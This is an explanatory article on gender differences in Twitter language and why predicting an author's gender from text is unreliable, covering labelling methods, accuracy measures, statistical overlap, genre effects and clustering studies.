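# Gender differences in language on Twitter and the limits of predicting an author's gender from text

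## What it means to predict an author's gender

Author profiling means estimating a writer's traits, such as gender or age, from their writing. Much of the research on gender drew on Twitter (renamed X in 2023), and most of that work dates from 2010 to 2020. On average, women and men on Twitter differed measurably in the words, symbols and topics they used. Programs built on those differences predicted an author's gender correctly more often than chance.

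A Dutch example shows how such a guess can go wrong. For *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014) ran an online game in which players guessed the gender of Twitter users from their posts. One user had written "I'm walking on sunshine <3 #and don't you feel good", then "lalaloveya <3", then "loveyou ;D" to a friend. Of the 181 players who judged this user, 77 percent guessed that the author was female, but he was a 16-year-old boy. His account showed that he talked mostly with female friends, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that he may have adapted his style to theirs. The players had reason to guess as they did, since hearts and emoticons were more common in women's posts, but that generalization did not fit this user.

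### Why Twitter, and who wanted to know

When most of these studies collected their data, a Twitter post, or tweet, could hold at most 140 characters, and anyone could read it unless its author chose otherwise. Mislove, Lehmann and colleagues (2012) reported in *Understanding the Demographics of Twitter Users* that over 91 percent of users had a public profile and message history. They worked with more than 1.7 billion messages from almost 55 million accounts. Twitter also provided an interface that sent researchers a continuous sample of public messages. Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2014), in *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media*, chose Twitter partly because its content was more public than Facebook's and, unlike blogs, came in a single format. They collected tweets for six months in 2011 and, after filtering, had 9.2 million from 14,464 people in the United States.

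Twitter profiles had fields for a screen name, a full name, a location, a web link and a short description, but none for gender. Anyone who wanted to know a user's gender had to infer it.

Advertisers wanted to target Twitter users by gender, so the company began predicting it. A beauty brand, for instance, could show a new line of cosmetics to women only. In *gender targeting for promoted products*, a post on the company's blog, Underwood (2012) acknowledged that Twitter did not ask people for their gender and that some people do not identify themselves by gender. The company inferred it from public signals such as profile names and the accounts a person followed. Underwood reported that a panel of human testers had found the predictions more than 90 percent accurate, but Twitter made no prediction where it could not make a reliable one, so the figure seems to leave out the hardest cases.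 Names also contributed to this accuracy by an unknown amount. Text-only accuracy, the share of authors a program classifies correctly from posts alone, is a different measure and is usually lower.

PAN's *Author Profiling 2017*, the task page of a competition in which teams predicted the gender and language variety of Twitter users, describes a different use, in forensics. When the author of a harassing text message is unknown, a forensic linguist would like to know what sort of person writes that way. The page also mentions companies that want to learn from blogs and product reviews what sort of people like or dislike their products.

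Social scientists were already using tweets to forecast elections and box-office returns without knowing whom the tweets represented. To find out, Mislove and colleagues compared users' first names with US birth records. They found a match for 64.2 percent of the American accounts in their data, and 71.8 percent of the matched users had a male name. Researchers can use such an estimate to give more weight to the posts of an under-represented group. Scott Hale of the Oxford Internet Institute has described a later project that uses profile information in 32 languages to re-weight an online sample so that it looks more like the offline population.

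### Sex, gender identity and gendered style

"Gender" in this research can refer to several things that do not always match. The US National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022) defines sex by a cluster of bodily traits, including chromosomes, hormones and anatomy. Gender identity is a core part of a person's sense of who they are. A transgender person's gender identity differs from the sex they were assigned at birth, and a nonbinary person's lies outside the categories of woman and man. Gender expression is how people signal their gender to others through appearance and behavior, which can include writing. *Gendered style* here means ways of writing that readers associate with women or with men.

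A tweet shows its author's style and topic. It doesn't directly show biological sex, and it reveals gender identity only when the author mentions it. The closest measure of identity in a dataset is usually self-reported gender, which a person states when asked or declares in a profile. Inferred gender is a guess by another person or a program. Researchers have often conflated these categories. For example, Nguyen and colleagues scored their players' guesses against what they called biological sex, although their annotators had inferred it from posts and online profiles.

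Researchers commonly blur sex and gender. Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, points out that surveys headed "Gender?" frequently offer "male" and "female" as answers, which are categories of sex. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, reviewed 176 papers on gender bias in language technology and found that 159 considered only women and men, and that about half never explicitly defined gender. They trace this to a "folk" model in which there are two genders, fixed for life and evident from the body. Larson leaves the choice of theory to researchers but asks them to say which one they hold and how they assigned people to categories, and to omit gender when their question does not need it.

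Readers can perceive gender in text that no woman or man wrote. In *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), 1,060 American adults held short text chats with a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue it, such as those behind chatbots. The researchers had instructed the model to come across as anything from "very masculine" to "very feminine". Although the participants knew that they were talking to an AI, their average ratings of its gender moved in the direction of the instruction. The ratings moved less far than the extreme labels implied. Feminine-prompted chats featured longer replies and words like "aww" and "sweetie", while masculine-prompted ones included shorter, blunter replies. The ratings also depended on the reader. For example, one participant rated a "very feminine" partner as slightly masculine because its knowledge of mixed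 martial arts called to mind a husband or brother.

Sociolinguists, who study how language varies with social life, would find little of this surprising, because they think people use language to present themselves. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of the field, describes speakers adjusting how they talk, consciously or not, to the setting and the impression they want to make. On this account gender is something people do, and they may do it differently with friends than at work. Much of the engineering literature instead treats gender as a "latent attribute", a hidden fact about the author that a good enough program can recover from the text. *Discriminating Gender on Twitter* (2011), by Burger, Henderson and colleagues, called gender identification "the obvious binary classification problem". An engineer sees the misclassified Dutch boy as an error that more data or a better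 method might remove, while a sociolinguist sees someone writing in a way that suits his friends. Bamman and colleagues, who built an accurate program themselves, accept that the statistical link between words and gender is real, but they object that a study which sorts everybody into two groups at the outset can only produce results about two groups.

### From labelled examples to a guess

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign new cases to categories. To build one for gender, researchers need accounts that already have a gender label ("woman" or "man"), whatever its source. They divide these accounts into training data and test data. The program uses the training data to calculate how strongly each word or symbol is associated with each label. The researchers then run it on the test data, which it has not processed before, and compare its guesses with the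 labels.

The division guards against overfitting, in which a program matches its training data so closely that it performs poorly on new data. Bamman and colleagues give the example of a word that occurs three times in men's posts and never in women's. An overfitted program would treat anyone who later used that word as almost certainly a man, regardless of everything else the person wrote. Burger and colleagues put about 147,000 users into their training data and about 18,000 into a test set that they did not use until they had chosen their best models. They used about 18,000 more as a development set for comparing versions of the program. They kept all of a user's tweets in the same set so that the program could not score well merely by recognizing an author from the training data.

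The following counts are invented. They describe a classifier's guesses about 1,000 test authors.

| | Guess: woman | Guess: man | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Label: woman | 510 | 90 | 600 |
| Label: man | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 630 | 370 | 1,000 |

Researchers call this a confusion table. Accuracy is the share of guesses that agree with the labels, here 510 plus 280 out of 1,000, or 79 percent. It should be compared with a baseline, the accuracy obtained by always guessing the larger group. Always guessing "woman" would be right for 600 of these authors, so the classifier improves on the baseline by 19 percentage points. Baselines differ between datasets. Always guessing "woman" would have scored about 55 percent on the data of Burger and colleagues, and always guessing "man" would have scored 56 percent on the data of Bamman and colleagues. PAN's competition listed a gender baseline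 of 50 percent.

The classifier can mistake women for men or men for women, and accuracy combines the two errors. It misclassified 90 of the 600 women (15 percent) and 120 of the 400 men (30 percent). Someone who sees only the output needs a different figure, the share of guesses that are wrong. Of the 370 authors the classifier labeled as men, 90 were women, so a guess of "man" was wrong about 24 percent of the time.

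The table has no row for nonbinary people. Researchers who use two gender labels either leave nonbinary people out or mislabel them, and readers can't tell which from the accuracy figure.

### Why a certain difference can give an uncertain guess

A difference between the averages of two groups can be beyond doubt while a guess about any one member remains poor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every author receives a score for some habit of writing. Women average 52 and men 48. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people spread around their average, of 10. A thousand women and a thousand men would then fall out roughly like this:

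| Score | Women | Men |
|---|---:|---:|
| Below 30 | 14 | 36 |
| 30 to 40 | 101 | 176 |
| 40 to 50 | 306 | 367 |
| 50 to 60 | 367 | 306 |
| 60 to 70 | 176 | 101 |
| Above 70 | 36 | 14 |

With 7,000 authors in each group, a gap of 4 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap is more than twenty times its standard error, the amount it would typically vary from one sample to another by chance, which is about 0.17 points. Yet the best available rule is to guess "woman" above 50 and "man" below, and it is right for only 58 percent of authors, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Even among the few authors who score above 70, more than a quarter are men.

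The standard error of the gap between the two groups' averages is σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation and n is the number of authors in each group, so it shrinks as researchers add authors. The accuracy of individual guesses depends instead on *d*, the gap divided by the standard deviation. Here *d* is 0.4, and adding authors does not change it. When the groups are equal in size and spread, the best possible accuracy is Φ(*d*/2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Reaching 80 percent accuracy would require a *d* of about 1.7, more than four times the value in this example.

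The same contrast appears in the Twitter data. Bamman and colleagues found that standard dictionary words made up 74.2 percent of the words women used and 74.9 percent of the words men used. The difference was statistically significant because there were so many tweets, but no reader would notice it. Emoticons and abbreviations differed more, making up 4.28 percent of women's words and 2.99 percent of men's. Classifiers combine thousands of weak signals into one score, which separates women from men better than any single habit does, but the scores of the two groups still overlap. Nguyen and colleagues plotted the share of players who guessed that each user was a man, and the women and the men did not form two separate groups.

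How much the overlap matters depends on how the predictions are used. In the confusion table above, the classifier labelled 63 percent of authors as women when the true share was 60 percent. It misclassified 210 people, but most of the mistakes cancelled out, and a researcher who knew the two error rates could correct the remaining difference. For an advertiser, a wrong guess means showing a cosmetics advertisement to someone who may not want it. An investigator with one harassing message is judging a single author, so errors cannot cancel out. A guess of "man" was wrong 24 percent of the time in the test data, but that rate would apply to the message's author only if they came from a similar population with the same proportions of women and men.

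## How researchers label accounts as women's or men's

A confusion table compares predictions with gender labels that are assumed to be correct. Twitter profiles had no gender field, so researchers took their labels from linked blogs, first names, photographs, survey answers, profile bios or the organizations an account was connected to. Each method leaves some people out and mislabels some of the others. The choice of method also affects how different women's and men's tweets appear.

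### Seed accounts and linked blogs

An early approach started with organizations that attract mostly one gender. For *Classifying latent user attributes in twitter*, Rao, Yarowsky and colleagues (2010) looked for users connected to hygiene products and to sororities and fraternities, which are women's and men's social clubs at American universities, then checked the accounts by hand. The work was slow and the dataset was small. Burger and colleagues give its size as 500 users, and Bamman and colleagues as 1,000.

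Bamman and colleagues object that this search builds assumptions about gender into the data, because it finds people with "very specific types of gendered identities." A retired woman who follows gardening accounts is unlikely to be included. If people with strongly gendered interests also write in more strongly gendered ways, the method will exaggerate the difference between women and men. In the earlier invented example, women's and men's average scores were 4 points apart, and the best possible accuracy was 58 percent. If the search instead found women and men whose averages were 10 points apart, with the same spread, the best possible accuracy would be 69 percent, even though women and men in general wrote the same way as before.

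Burger and colleagues wanted a larger dataset in many languages. Many Twitter users link to their blogs in their profiles, and several blog sites asked members to choose a gender from a menu. The researchers followed the links automatically and copied the answers, which gave them labels for about 184,000 Twitter users. These labels are self-reported, though users chose them on the blog sites rather than on Twitter.

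To check the labels, Burger and colleagues read the Twitter bios of 1,000 randomly chosen users. Of these, 150 contained an obvious gender cue, such as "mother to 3 boys". 136 of those users had also stated a gender on their blog, and it matched the cue in every case. Given the sample size, the true disagreement rate could still plausibly be as high as about 2 percent. The check also covers only people who mention their gender in both places. Burger and colleagues acknowledge that some people may misrepresent their gender consistently, but they thought the effort involved made this unlikely to be common.

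The method excludes everyone without a linked blog. Of the bloggers identified, 22.7 percent had not stated a gender, and they tweeted less than those who had. But very few spam accounts had blogs, so the dataset contained little advertising.

### First names

Bamman and colleagues used first names. US Social Security records show how many girls and boys received each name, and the researchers assigned each user the gender most common for their name. They kept only the roughly 9,000 names that occurred more than 1,000 times, which excluded people whose names are rare in the United States. The remaining names were seldom ambiguous, and the median user had a name that belonged to one gender 99.6 percent of the time. The researchers assumed that most people on Twitter gave their real names.

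Some names are much less informative. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) gives the example of Leslie. If 77 percent of the Leslies in the birth records are women, a program that labels every Leslie a woman will be wrong about 23 percent of them, and adding more records will not reduce that error. A researcher who needs only the total number of women can do better by counting each Leslie as 0.77 of a woman. Neither approach can produce a non-binary label, because the birth records contain only girls and boys.

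A name's gender also depends on place. Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy. In *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification*, Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore (2023) combined 36 sources covering more than 150 countries. Their program estimates the gender of each name from all the sources, rates each source by how well it agrees with those estimates, then recalculates the estimates with more weight on the higher-rated sources. It repeats this until the results stop changing. They found that their method and others were already close to the best accuracy that names allow, and that adding data or details such as country was unlikely to improve accuracy much.

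Lockhart and colleagues asked 19,924 people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals for their gender, then compared the answers with the output of four tools that infer gender from names. The most popular tool, genderize.io, was wrong about 4.6 percent of them and misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men. Its error rate was 43 percent for Chinese women and 13 percent for Chinese men, while White and Hispanic authors had lower rates than other groups. It was wrong about every non-binary author because its only possible labels were "woman" and "man".

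Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026) found the same geographical pattern in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*. They ran three tools on the names of 11,999 marathon finishers from 137 countries, whose self-reported gender appeared in the race results. The table shows error rates when the tools were not given the runner's country. The regional figures include the few names that a tool could not classify.

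| Tool | Women labelled men | Men labelled women | All errors, Europe | All errors, Asia |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NamSor | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0.4% | 12.8% |
| Gender API | 12.1% | 4.7% | 2.4% | 18.6% |
| genderize.io | 9.4% | 6.3% | 2.4% | 17.3% |

The error rates for runners from China were between 23 and 28 percent. Many Chinese given names are gender-neutral. Others are written with different characters for women and men but look identical in the Latin alphabet, so converting them removes the information a tool would need.

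Researchers can reduce errors by discarding uncertain names, but this leaves more people unlabelled. When Sebo and colleagues used NamSor to label runners and accepted only guesses with at least 90 percent confidence, the error rate among labelled names fell from 4.8 to 1.1 percent, but the share of runners who were either mislabelled or unlabelled rose from 4.8 to 21.7 percent.

Twitter users could enter any name, whereas journal authors and marathon runners usually give their real ones. Rao, Wang and Lerman (2025), in *Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights*, applied the name-based program by Van Buskirk and colleagues to 5.4 million users who had tweeted about abortion in 2022 and obtained a label for only 2.9 million. For 511,940 users, they could compare the label with gendered words in the bio, and the two agreed 78 percent of the time. The program gave the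 matching label to 87 percent of users whose bios suggested a man and 72 percent of those whose bios suggested a woman.

Women may also be more likely to hide their names. *Privacy and Twitter in Qatar* (2016) reports that women in the Arab world tended to hide their names and gender online, and that Arabic names were often written in a mix of Arabic and Latin characters. The researchers therefore abandoned automatic labeling and had people examine each account.

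### Annotators and surveys

A human annotator can infer gender from a combination of name, photograph, bio and tweets, but the label still reflects what the annotator expects women and men to look like or write about. If the annotator reads the tweets, the label is no longer independent of the language the researcher wants to study. Nguyen and colleagues' annotators, for example, used posts as well as online profiles.

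Liu and Ruths had paid online workers label users from their profile pictures alone. The resulting dataset contained 12,681 users, 8,232 labelled female and 4,449 labelled male. This approach depends on the picture showing the user, since workers can infer little from a cartoon or a photograph of a cat. Labelled datasets also shrink over time. *Gender Inference using Statistical Name Characteristics in Twitter* (2016) reported that only 9,060 of the accounts were still accessible. Of the accounts labelled female, 32 percent had disappeared, compared with 22 percent of those labelled male. Some users had probably closed their accounts or made them private. Anyone who reuses such a dataset is therefore studying a somewhat different group of users.

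The most direct method is to ask people their gender. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, a 2018 evaluation of name tools, recommends this for both accuracy and ethics, since it avoids assigning people to categories and allows for more than two. But a survey of Twitter users reaches only those who agree to take part and share their account names, so it yields far fewer accounts than an automatic method. Researchers can also discard answers other than woman or man. Van Buskirk and colleagues tested their program on 7,188 American academics who had answered the question "What is your gender?" They left out the fewer than 1 percent who had chosen "Other identity" or "Prefer not to say".

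### Pronouns and other words in bios

Some Twitter users state their gender, or something close to it, in their bios. Pronoun lists such as "she/her" are the easiest statements for a program to find. Tucker and Jones (2023), in *Pronoun Lists in Profile Bios Display Increased Prevalence*, studied 5.45 million active US accounts from the first half of 2022. About 2.2 percent of bios contained "she/her", 1.6 percent "he/him" and 0.4 percent "they/them". A little under 5 percent contained a pronoun list of some kind, including mixed lists such as "she/they".

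These users were not typical of Twitter. Tucker and Jones found that words associated with left-wing politics, sexual identity and gaming were unusually common in bios with pronouns, while words associated with right-wing politics, religion, sports and finance were unusually rare. A classifier trained on these accounts could learn how women and men write within one part of Twitter and do worse on other accounts.

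Pronouns can reveal non-binary users, whom name lists always miss. However, a person's pronouns are not the same as their gender identity, and many pronoun lists do not fit into two categories. In *Nonbinary pronouns in X (Twitter) bios*, a study of 1,980 accounts, Loureiro-Porto and Ariza-Fernández found that non-binary users tended to prefer combinations such as "they/she" to "they" alone. Rao, Wang and Lerman counted "they/she" as a woman's bio and "they/he" as a man's, so some of the people they treated as correctly labelled may have been non-binary.

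Their list also included family words such as "mother", "wife", "father" and "husband". These words match more people than pronouns do, but they can refer to someone other than the account's owner. A man who wrote "I love my wife" would match the list for women. Some of the 22 percent disagreement between names and bios may come from errors in the bio labels, and the comparison cannot show how much.

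Women and men also choose to disclose different things. *Male, Female, and Nonbinary Differences in UK Twitter Self-descriptions* (Thelwall, Thelwall and Fairclough, 2021) compared the bios of 409,487 British users from 2020. Women, men and non-binary users used 1,474 words at significantly different rates. Women mentioned relationships, qualifications, pets and illnesses much more often, men more often declared political and sports affiliations, and non-binary users discussed sexuality more. Words for one's own gender or character also varied. "Queen" and "feisty" were typical of women's bios, "dude" and "legend" of men's, and "enby" (from "NB", for non-binary) and "witch" of non-binary people's. Thelwall and colleagues think their method probably missed some of the non-binary differences.

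Because women write more about relationships, a search for family words is likely to find a larger share of women than of men. Burger and colleagues saw a similar imbalance. Women made up 55 percent of their labelled users overall, but 70 percent of the bios in which the researchers found an explicit gender cue belonged to women.

### One set of users, several gender ratios

In *Beyond names*, Fränti, Järviö and colleagues applied several labelling methods to the same 343,149 users, mostly from the United States, Britain and Australia. They compared the results with labels that students had assigned by hand to a small subset. One method was M3, a machine-learning program that estimates gender from profile information. M3 can also use pictures, but the researchers did not give it any.

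| Method | Users labelled | Agreement with students | Labelled women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First names | 44% | 72% | 43% |
| Pronouns | 3% | 96% | 63% |
| Gendered words in bios | 6% | 84% | 46% |
| M3, any confidence | 63% | 65% | 38% |
| M3, at least 95% confidence | 28% | 79% | 26% |

Depending on the method, women make up 26 to 63 percent of the labelled users. The students' figure was 35 percent. Pronouns look by far the most accurate, but the students could read the bios, so the 96 percent partly reflects their willingness to accept the pronouns given there. The low figure for names may be because the program searched every part of a username and display name for a first name, and so could pick up names that weren't the user's own.

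### What a wrong label does to reported accuracy

Suppose a classifier guesses correctly for a share *a* of authors, and a share *e* of the labels are wrong. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the reported accuracy is *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*. The second term covers authors for whom the guess and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. A classifier that is right 80 percent of the time would score 77 percent if 5 percent of the labels were wrong, and 67 percent if 22 percent were wrong. Even a perfect classifier would score only 1 − *e*, the share of labels that are correct.

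Unequal label errors can also make a classifier seem less accurate for one gender when it is equally accurate for both. For example, suppose a classifier correctly classifies about 80 percent of 1,000 women and 80 percent of 1,000 men, but the labels record 100 of the women as men and 20 of the men as women. The classifier will appear to be correct for about 79 percent of the accounts labeled as women but only 74 percent of those labeled as men. Its accuracy seems lower for men because more of the accounts labeled as men are mislabeled.

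Labelling errors and classifier errors are often related in practice, which can make the reported accuracy too high. For example, a name tool might label many Chinese women in a dataset as men. If these women share topics or turns of phrase, a classifier trained on the data may learn to treat their way of writing as male. When it classifies another such woman as a man, the guess will count as correct because the same tool has mislabelled her in the test data. Sebo and colleagues raise a similar objection to most published evaluations of name tools, which took people's "true" gender from names, institutional pages or web searches. Only a test against self-reported gender would expose the shared error.

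## How women's and men's tweets differ, and what lies behind the averages

Despite errors in the gender labels, researchers have repeatedly found differences in how women and men write online. Bamman and colleagues, who labelled the gender of 14,464 American Twitter users by first name, studied these differences both in single words and across whole groups of authors. They kept only people who wrote mainly in English and had exchanged messages with between 4 and 100 other users. An exchange counted if each person had addressed the other at least once, at least two weeks apart. These rules removed most spam accounts, companies and celebrities, along with anyone who used Twitter mainly to read. The findings therefore describe people who talked to friends on Twitter in the first half of 2011.

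### Finding the gender markers

A gender marker is a word or writing habit that one gender uses significantly more often in a given dataset. To find markers, Bamman and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent items in the tweets, including emoticons and punctuation marks, and counted how many women and how many men had used each one. Women made up 44 percent of all authors, so they should also make up about 44 percent of those who used a word unrelated to gender. If 1,000 authors used a word and 450 of them were women, the small difference could easily be chance, but 600 would be very hard to explain by chance.

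With so many words to test, some will look like markers by chance. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. At that threshold, about 500 of 10,000 words could pass as women's markers even if women and men wrote identically. The researchers therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. More than 500 words still passed for each gender, and the researchers examined the strongest 500 for each. The table gives examples.

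| Type of word | More common among women | More common among men |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | most pronoun markers, including "u" and "ur" | |
| Emotion words | "sad", "love", "glad" | |
| Emoticons | :) and :D and ;) | |
| Family and friends | "mom", "sister", "husband", "bff" | "wife", "bro", "bruh" |
| Abbreviations and sounds | "lol", "omg", "ugh", "hmmm" | |
| Agreement | "okay", "yes", "yesss" | "yessir" |
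| Negation | "nooo", "cannot" | "nah", "nobody", "ain't" |
| Swearing | "darn" | most swear words |
| Names and products | | "lebron", "iphone", "apple's" |

Some of these markers reflect people's lives more than their style. More women wrote "husband" and more men wrote "wife" because most married people have a spouse of the other sex. Other markers, such as stretched words ("yesss") and emoticons, seem closer to habits of expression.

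Many, but not all, of the results matched earlier research. Previous studies had disagreed about emoticons, hesitations and words of agreement, and Bamman and colleagues found that all three were women's markers. In the small dataset of Rao, Yarowsky and colleagues, the only words strongly associated with men had been "yeah" and "yea". Earlier work had also linked articles ("a", "the") and quantifiers ("many", "few") to men and conjunctions to women. Bamman and colleagues found no such pattern, except that more women used "&".

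The test may have found no gender difference in articles because it counted only whether an author had ever used a word, not how often. The average author in the dataset had posted more than 600 tweets, and nearly everyone who writes that much in English will have used "the". The test could therefore hardly detect that men write "the" slightly more often, though it can detect that more men mention LeBron James.

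### Significant differences and noticeable ones

Bamman and colleagues sorted all 10,000 items into eight categories to compare how often women and men used different kinds of words. Two of the researchers sorted the items independently, agreed on 90 percent, and settled the rest in discussion with the third. The rates below are per hundred words, counting punctuation marks and emoticons as words.

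| Category | Women | Men | Higher rate |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Dictionary words | 74.2 | 74.9 | men, by 1% |
| Punctuation | 14.6 | 14.2 | women, by 3% |
| Emoticons and unpronounceable abbreviations | 4.28 | 2.99 | women, by 43% |
| Pronounceable non-dictionary words ("luv") | 3.55 | 3.35 | women, by 6% |
| Named entities (people, teams, products) | 1.94 | 2.51 | men, by 29% |
| Numbers | 0.83 | 0.99 | men, by 19% |
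| Taboo words | 0.47 | 0.69 | men, by 47% |
| Hashtags | 0.16 | 0.18 | men, by about 13% |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant, even the difference of two hashtags per ten thousand words, because the corpus is so large. If tweets averaged ten words and women and men wrote equal amounts, the 9.2 million tweets would contain 46 million words from each gender. The standard error of the difference in dictionary words would then be about 0.009 percentage points, and the observed difference of 0.7 points is more than 70 times as large. With only 2,000 words from each gender, the standard error would be 1.4 points, and the same difference would be indistinguishable from chance.

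The true standard errors are larger, because that calculation treats each word as independent evidence, when someone who swears once, for example, will probably swear again. They are still small in a dataset with thousands of authors.

Percentages can also make a difference seem larger than it is. Men used taboo words 47 percent more often than women, but these words were rare in both groups, at about one in 145 words for men and one in 213 for women. Someone who read a handful of tweets from each group would quite likely find no taboo words in either.

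### "Women are involved, men are informational"

Researchers often sum up long lists of gender markers by describing women's language as "involved" and men's as "informational", a distinction that grew out of comparisons between speech and writing. Involved language connects the writer with an audience, and researchers usually measure it by counting features such as "I", "you", present-tense verbs and contractions. Informational language conveys facts about the world, and they usually measure it by counting features such as prepositions, longer words and adjectives placed before nouns.

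On Twitter, women used more pronouns and emotion words, and men used more names and numbers. *Gender Differences in Language Use* (2008) found a similar pattern in over 14,000 text files from 70 studies. Women used more words for psychological and social processes, while men referred more to the properties of objects and to impersonal topics.

Bamman and colleagues object that the labels do not fit the words. Many of the names in men's tweets belonged to athletes and teams. Someone who tweets about last night's game names people and organizations, but he also shows which team he supports and talks to other fans, which is a form of involvement. Other summaries have the same problem. Women's use of "nooo" and "yayyy" suggests that their language is more expressive, but men swear more, and swearing is expressive too. Women's lower rate of swearing suggests that they prefer standard language,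 yet they use "omg" and "lol" more than men do.

Park, Yaden and colleagues (2016), in *Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men*, used Facebook posts to test a related claim, that women's language is warmer and men's more assertive. They used a program to group words that tended to occur in the same posts into 1,281 topics, one of which contained "government", "freedom" and "rights". They then rated each topic for warmth and assertiveness, based on the personalities of the people who used it most among about 15,800 who had taken a personality test. Topics that women used more were considerably warmer than those men used more and, contrary to earlier reviews, slightly more assertive.

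This method doesn't rely on a researcher's impression of what a word conveys, but it assumes that a topic popular with assertive people is itself assertive language, which need not be true. Sociable people may write about parties, for example, without trying to influence anyone. The result supports the summary's claim about warmth, but it gives no reason to think women write less forcefully.

### Diaries and link blogs

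Any such summary also leaves open whether women and men write differently about the same things or write about different things. Herring and Paolillo (2006), in *Gender and genre variation in weblogs*, tried to separate the two possibilities. They started with the Gender Genie, a website popular with bloggers that guessed an author's gender from the frequency of ordinary words like "the" and "she". Other researchers had developed its algorithm on books and other printed texts.

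Herring and Paolillo knew from earlier work that women wrote more diary-style blogs, while men wrote almost all "filter" blogs, which linked to and commented on outside events. That imbalance could produce a gender difference even if gender had no effect on wording. Suppose diaries contain "I" six times per hundred words and filter blogs twice, whoever writes them. If 70 percent of women's blogs and 30 percent of men's are diaries, women will average 4.8 uses of "I" per hundred words and men 3.2. A researcher who doesn't separate the two genres will conclude that women refer to themselves 50 percent more often.

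To prevent this, the researchers assembled 127 entries from 44 blogs, split almost equally among women's diary entries, men's diary entries, women's filter entries and men's filter entries. They counted six kinds of pronoun supposed to be typical of women and six features supposed to be typical of men, such as "the", "a" and numbers. They then estimated how well the author's gender and the entry's genre each predicted the counts.

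Gender had no significant overall effect on either set of features, but genre affected both. Diary entries contained more of the supposedly female words and filter entries more of the supposedly male ones. One man's diary entry about his blog and a contest he was running had about 9 percent "female" words and 6 percent "male" ones. A woman's filter entry on the Iraq war had roughly 3 percent "female" words and 10 percent "male" ones.

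A few features still differed by gender within the genres. Women used "we", "he" and quantifiers more, and men used "you" and numbers more. Three of these five differences were in the predicted direction, and two were in the opposite direction.

Herring and Paolillo also pasted 66 of the entries into the Gender Genie. It identified the author's gender correctly 45.5 percent of the time, no better than chance. When they treated its output as a guess about genre, with "female" meaning diary, it was right 61 percent of the time. Random guessing would do that well about one time in twenty, so this is only weak evidence that the website was detecting genre.

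The main result also rests on only 127 entries, so the study could have missed differences as small as many of those on Twitter. It covered only grammatical words, and the researchers expected that differences in politeness or expressiveness might remain even within a genre. Women's and men's blogs still differed on average, but much of the difference in grammatical words seems to come from the kind of text people chose to write, with women writing more diaries.

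More recent evidence from résumés suggests that genre does not explain all the differences between women's and men's writing. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations*, a 2025 study of Chinese job applicants, compared how women and men described their work experience. Men's résumés were longer and mentioned locations and quantities more, while women wrote sentences with about 8 percent more words and used a larger vocabulary. Some of the differences were substantial and others small. Although the genre was the same, the topics may not have been, since women and men who had worked in different jobs would have had different things to describe.

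### Sorting authors without using gender

Twitter posts don't divide neatly into diaries and filters. Bamman and colleagues therefore let a program find groups of authors who used similar words, without telling it anyone's gender. They first removed some of the men at random so that women and men were equally numerous. The program then worked as follows:

1. It represented each author as a list of 10,000 numbers, one for how often the author had used each word.
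2. It assigned every author at random to one of twenty groups, or clusters.
3. It calculated the average word use of each cluster.
4. It moved each author to the cluster whose average was most like the author's own word use.
5. It recalculated the averages and moved the authors again, repeating this until the clusters settled.

The outcome can depend on the random start, so the researchers ran the procedure 25 times and kept the version that fitted the data best. They looked at the gender labels only afterwards.

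The researchers left out three clusters that had fewer than 100 authors. Of the remaining seventeen, fourteen were at least 60 percent female or 60 percent male, so gender was strongly related to wording even though the program had not used it. But the mostly female clusters differed from one another, as did the mostly male ones. The table compares some of these clusters with the averages for all women and all men, again in rates per hundred words.

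| Group and some of its typical words | Share of women | Dictionary words | Emoticons and abbreviations | Taboo words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All women | 100% | 74.2 | 4.28 | 0.47 |
| All men | 0% | 74.9 | 2.99 | 0.69 |
| "hubs", "recipes", "blogging" | 90% | 75.6 | 3.27 | 0.14 |
| "hipster", "#idol", "totes" | 63% | 77.1 | 1.84 | 0.52 |
| "lmfaoo", "wyd", "#oomf" | 56% | 72.3 | 4.78 | 1.69 |
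| "finna", "lls", "wyd" | 26% | 69.0 | 5.95 | 2.32 |
| "api", "portal", "developer" | 15% | 77.7 | 1.51 | 0.34 |
| "#nhl", "#mlb", "qb" | 11% | 75.9 | 1.60 | 0.36 |

On average, women used fewer dictionary words than men. Yet the cluster with the largest share of women, 90 percent, used more dictionary words than men did and fewer informal spellings (1.93 per hundred words, against 3.35 for men). Its most typical word was "hubs", short for "husband", and the researchers think its members may have been older than other users. The "hipster" cluster, also mostly women, used emoticons and abbreviations less often than the average man.

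Some mostly male clusters also reversed the overall gender patterns. The cluster with "finna", a spelling of "fixing to", had features of African-American English. Its authors used the fewest dictionary words of any cluster and many more emoticons and abbreviations than the average woman. Four other mostly male clusters, concerned with software, marketing, politics and sports, used taboo words less often than women did overall. In two of these, many people seemed to be tweeting about work, where swearing could have consequences.

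Swearing rates varied far more between clusters than between women and men, ranging from 0.10 to 2.32 per hundred words across clusters. One cluster with a slight majority of women had a rate more than double the male average. According to Edinburgh University Press' *How do women and men swear on Twitter, and why does it matter?* (2021), age and context matter much more than gender alone, and a study of about eighteen million tweets found that women and men did not differ so much in how they swore. University of Eastern Finland's *Massive dataset reveals people swear on social media more with acquaintances* describes a 2025 study in which people swore more among acquaintances than among friends.

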